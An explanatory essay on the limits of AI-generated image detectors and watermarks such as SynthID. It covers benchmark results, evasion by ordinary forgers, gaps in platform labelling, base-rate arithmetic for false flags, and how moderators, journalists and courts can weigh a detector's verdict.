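A detector that a determined forger can evade may still catch people who don't try to hide what they did. The fake picture of Mitch McConnell on life support, for example, still had its SynthID watermark. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a SynthID watermark showed that a picture of the British home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab came from OpenAI's tools. If most people who post synthetic pictures are this careless, even a detector with known weaknesses will expose many fakes.

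The careless people whom an evadable detector catches may not be the ones an examiner most needs to catch. Someone who fakes evidence for a lawsuit or an election campaign has good reason to test the picture first, and if it passes, the detector's verdict makes the fake more convincing. iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026) raises this objection to Google's public checker, which its headline calls a trap that will give malicious actors the best certificate of authenticity.

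Both arguments depend on how many forgers take countermeasures. Published fact checks are poor evidence of this, because a fake is much easier to confirm when its watermark survives.

### Fakes in circulation

*WildAIGC-Bench* tests detectors on pictures that people have posted. It contains 600 AI-generated or edited images, many of which circulated as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table gives average results for three kinds of detector and the result for the most accurate of the 24 detectors tested.

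| Detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 28% | 12% |
| Six language models trained to examine images | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose AI models | 52% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model | 60% | 1.6% |

These rates are far below what the same visual detectors achieve elsewhere. PE-518, for example, averaged 95% accuracy on eight other collections, counting fakes and photographs equally, but 61% here. Guessing would give 50%. Combining detectors helps less than one might hope, because at least three quarters of the 24 classified the same 37% of the fakes as real.

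The benchmark doesn't record whether anyone tried to disguise a picture, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from deliberate evasion. Compression, small edits and unfamiliar generators could explain much of it. Detectors also struggled on Deepfake-Eval-2024, an earlier collection of deepfakes from social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it and that no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

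The true detection rate could be even lower. *WildAIGC-Bench* includes only fakes that someone had documented, for example in a creator's disclosure or a published investigation, so it leaves out fakes that nobody exposed. The general-purpose models may also have been trained on some of the pictures.

Those models also relied partly on what surrounded the picture. When the researchers cropped captions and other surrounding material out of 126 of the fakes, the models' average detection rate fell by 13 percentage points. In one example, GPT-5.6 rejected a picture of a train because of a visible watermark from the video generator Sora, then accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage. Chatbots can be unreliable even when the answer is already public. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims online, and multiple models gave misinformation both before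 and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. The benchmark includes 20 edited photographs with their originals, and in 17 pairs most detectors accepted both versions. One edited picture served as evidence that someone had cleared a fire hazard, but the edit had removed two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors correctly told that picture and its original apart.

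### Evasion without expertise

*WildFakeToolBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a forger could evade detection using advice from the web. The researchers gathered 220 public sources, including Reddit threads and photography blogs, and used a small language model to turn the advice into 156 image-processing programs. All of them run on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, so a forger needs little money, and following the advice takes no knowledge of forensics.

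They applied the programs to 105 generated pictures and tested six detectors. Depending on the detector, the average program disguised 3% to 23% of the pictures the detector had originally caught, and the best program disguised 25% to 100%. Success against one detector often didn't carry over to another. For example, a program that imitates printing and scanning a picture got 25% of the pictures past one detector but only 4% past another.

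In these figures, a picture counts as a success if any of its five versions passed. In another test, Li and colleagues tried every combination of eight programs, most of which they chose because they had worked well. For each detector, more than 80% of the pictures had at least one version that passed, but each picture had up to 1,275 versions. An untrained forger with a single attempt will therefore usually fail against most of these detectors, but one who can check the results has a much better chance.

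The versions also had to stay similar to the original by an automatic measure, which doesn't guarantee that they looked natural. The study used only generated pictures, so it doesn't show how many real photographs the detectors would flag. The average program did worst against FakeVLM. That detector is hard to evade because it flags images so readily, but it isn't much use, since it wrongly flagged almost half of the photographs in *WildAIGC-Bench*.

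### Missing marks and unread ones

A forger has no watermark to remove if the generator never added one. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. The study found a machine-readable mark in 19 and an invisible watermark in only eight. It found no mark in the other 31, although its tools could have missed an undisclosed watermark. Companies that built generators on someone else's model often left out the marks that the model's developer used in its own products.

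That was before the EU's marking requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, which gave systems already on the market four more months to comply. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the marking of AI output as limited but growing, and most common for images. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. For most of the tools, these signals were only metadata, which is easy to remove. The researchers found SynthID only in files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway.

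They then posted the files on four social networks without disguising them. The networks labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%) as AI-generated, including 14 of 17 on Instagram and seven of 17 on X. The researchers also examined a sample of posts by other users about subjects such as war and elections. The platforms had labelled only a third of the posts that the researchers judged to be deepfakes. These posts had a median of 160,000 views. The sample was small and the researchers may have misjudged some posts, but the upload test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

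These results support the practical case for detectors but reflect poorly on the platforms. Many unlabelled fakes get through without any clever evasion because a platform misses or ignores a signal that is still in the file. The platforms also removed most of the metadata from uploaded files, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools look for generally survived. By checking for those signals, a platform could catch more fakes from the careless majority of forgers.

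Partial labelling can mislead viewers, however. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI labels made people more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If viewers expect a platform to label fakes, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

### A million images

Suppose a platform checks a million images, 1% of them synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of ordinary fakes but only 5% of those that a forger has altered to evade it. It also wrongly flags 1% of genuine images.

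If a tenth of the fakes are adapted, there are 9,000 ordinary fakes and 1,000 adapted ones. The detector catches

0.95 × 9,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 8,600

and wrongly flags

0.01 × 990,000 = 9,900

genuine images. If every fake is adapted, it catches only 500 and wrongly flags just as many genuine images as before. The third row of the table returns to the first case but assumes a false positive rate of 0.1%.

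| Adapted fakes | False positive rate | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1% | 8,600 | 9,900 | 46% |
| All | 1% | 500 | 9,900 | 5% |
| A tenth | 0.1% | 8,600 | 990 | 90% |

In the first case, the detector catches 86% of all fakes, which is a strong reason to use it. But more than half of its flags are wrong, so the platform can't treat a flag as proof. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would make flags more reliable than any plausible improvement in detection would. In the third row, the stricter detector still catches as many fakes, which would require a better detector. If the platform only raised the old detector's threshold, it would catch about 7,300 fakes, assuming the scores follow bell curves.

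In the first case, adapted fakes are only a tenth of all fakes, but they make up 950 of the 1,400 that the detector misses, or about two thirds. Someone who investigates only flagged images will therefore be misled about how forgers work, because almost none of the fakes they find will be adapted.

If all the fakes are adapted, the platform also learns almost nothing from a clean result. An image that passes still has a 0.96% chance of being synthetic, down from 1% before the check. In the first case, the chance falls to 0.14%.

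The 95% detection rate is generous, given the results on circulating fakes. At the rates Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved in *WildAIGC-Bench*, the platform would catch 6,000 fakes and wrongly flag about 15,500 genuine images.

Fact-checkers work with a very different mix of genuine and synthetic content. AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). If a quarter of 10,000 images are synthetic and a tenth of those are adapted, the detector in the first case catches 2,150 fakes and wrongly flags only 75 genuine images, so 97% of its flags are correct. A clean result is less reassuring here, because 4.5% of the images that pass are synthetic. If all the fakes are adapted, 24% of the images that pass are synthetic, almost the same share as before the check. A fact-checker can therefore get good leads from a detector that would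 be a poor basis for automatic removal on a platform.

### Genuine pictures that look fake

On October 21, 2026, two weeks after Google opened its SynthID checker to everyone, Full Fact reported that the tool had flagged five apparently real images shared by politicians. Google later updated the detector, which suggests that at least some of the flags were mistakes. Others may have been correct, since a politician might not know that a staff member had used an AI tool to brighten a photograph or remove an object from the background. Five cases don't reveal the error rate. Google says people make a million verification requests a day, so even a false positive rate of 0.01% could produce up to 100 wrong flags daily, and rare errors can do serious damage when they affect politicians' photographs.

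In July, Lead Stories (2026) found a separate problem with Google's Gemini app. Its answer about a second file depended on the first one in the same chat. For instance, Gemini failed to find the watermark in a marked video after someone first gave it an unmarked image. Several staff members reproduced the pattern with different files. Lead Stories suspects the fault lies in connecting the detector to a chatbot, which would mean the watermark itself was working.

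Someone can also put a false mark on a genuine picture on purpose, to make people dismiss it. How hard this is depends on the mark:

- Anyone can add ordinary metadata that describes a photograph as AI-generated. A signed record requires a trusted signing key or a device that can be tricked into signing.
- The open-source watermark that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have used comes with a public encoder, so a forger can add it to any picture without an attack.
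- SynthID's private encoder and picture-dependent pattern make its mark difficult to copy. But a forger with an ordinary account may be able to have an AI service make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and the service then adds the watermark itself.

In the last case, the watermark is authentic and the checker correctly reports that AI edited the file. The forger deceives people by letting them conclude that the whole scene is invented. Making the watermark more secret would not prevent this, because the forger never has to break it.

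The 79% success rate reported earlier for attacks on text watermarks applies only to attackers who had access to the detector's internals. Forgers can also target passive detectors. Attacks have made real photographs look synthetic, and forgers can plant a sensor noise pattern in a picture to make it appear to come from the wrong camera.

Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph often doesn't need to alter it. They can run it through several detectors and publish the most damaging result. If the error rates in NewsGuard's small test held in general and the five tools erred independently, 55% of genuine photographs would be flagged by at least one of them. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that detection tools generally need high resolution to recognize a real image, which is a serious limitation for pictures copied from social media.

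Such a result is useful to someone accused of wrongdoing because many people already doubt their own judgement. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, reported by Gulf Today (2026), only 3% of people in the UK found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine or AI-generated. Researchers call the benefit guilty people get from this uncertainty the liar's dividend. A clean result is unlikely to persuade people who know that a forger could have evaded the detector.

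### What a verdict can support

Bayes' rule gives the weight of a detector's result, as it did for a camera signature. In the example above, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is fake by 95 if any fake would be ordinary, but only by 5 if it would be adapted to evade the detector. A clean result divides the odds by about 20 in the first situation and hardly changes them in the second. The detector's result doesn't show which situation applies, so the examiner has to judge that from who had a reason to fake the image and what they could have known about the detector.

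For content moderation, this makes a flag a reasonable basis for steps that are easy to reverse, such as sending an image to a human reviewer. If the false positive rate is very low, a flag may also justify an automatic label, especially one limited to what the check found. Deleting a post or closing an account based on a flag would be much harder to justify, because in the first case above most of the affected users would have done nothing wrong.

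A watermark also doesn't show whether a picture breaks a rule. EU guidelines on deepfakes, which Rijsbosch and colleagues used in their audit, exclude minor changes such as cropping and colour correction, but a positive SynthID result can mean either an invented scene or a photograph that someone has lightly edited with AI. A genuine photograph with a false date can also mislead people without any use of AI. Full Fact warns that misleading uses of genuine information are more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that asking whether AI made something avoids harder questions about moderation and trust in institutions.

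Journalists can use a detector's verdict as a reason to investigate and as one piece of evidence among several. The Intercept's reporting on the White House photograph of a woman in tears during her arrest shows why. Gemini reported a watermark in the picture, and Google confirmed that its system had found one. The Intercept also compared the picture with a version posted by Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, which appeared to be the original. The woman's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not been crying. When Gemini later contradicted its own finding, the comparison and the lawyer's account still supported the story.

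A clean result needs more cautious wording. A newsroom can name the tools it used and report that they found no sign of AI, as Matthew Stamm did with the McConnell photograph, but it shouldn't call the picture authentic on that basis alone.

Courts face the hardest version of the problem, since a party who submits a false picture has the motive and the time to alter it to evade detection. A clean result from a well-known detector is therefore weak evidence that the picture is real. A flag is stronger evidence, but the party who submitted the picture can ask how often the detector wrongly flags pictures of the same kind and quality. For watermark checkers, there may be no independent measurement of that error rate. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that the EU's marking rules don't require anyone outside the company to audit a mark and don't set a shared test for it.

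But a court can order a party to produce the original file, or it can question the person who took the picture. In the fire-safety case, no detector could tell the edited photograph from the real one, but comparing the two shows at once that the vehicles are missing.
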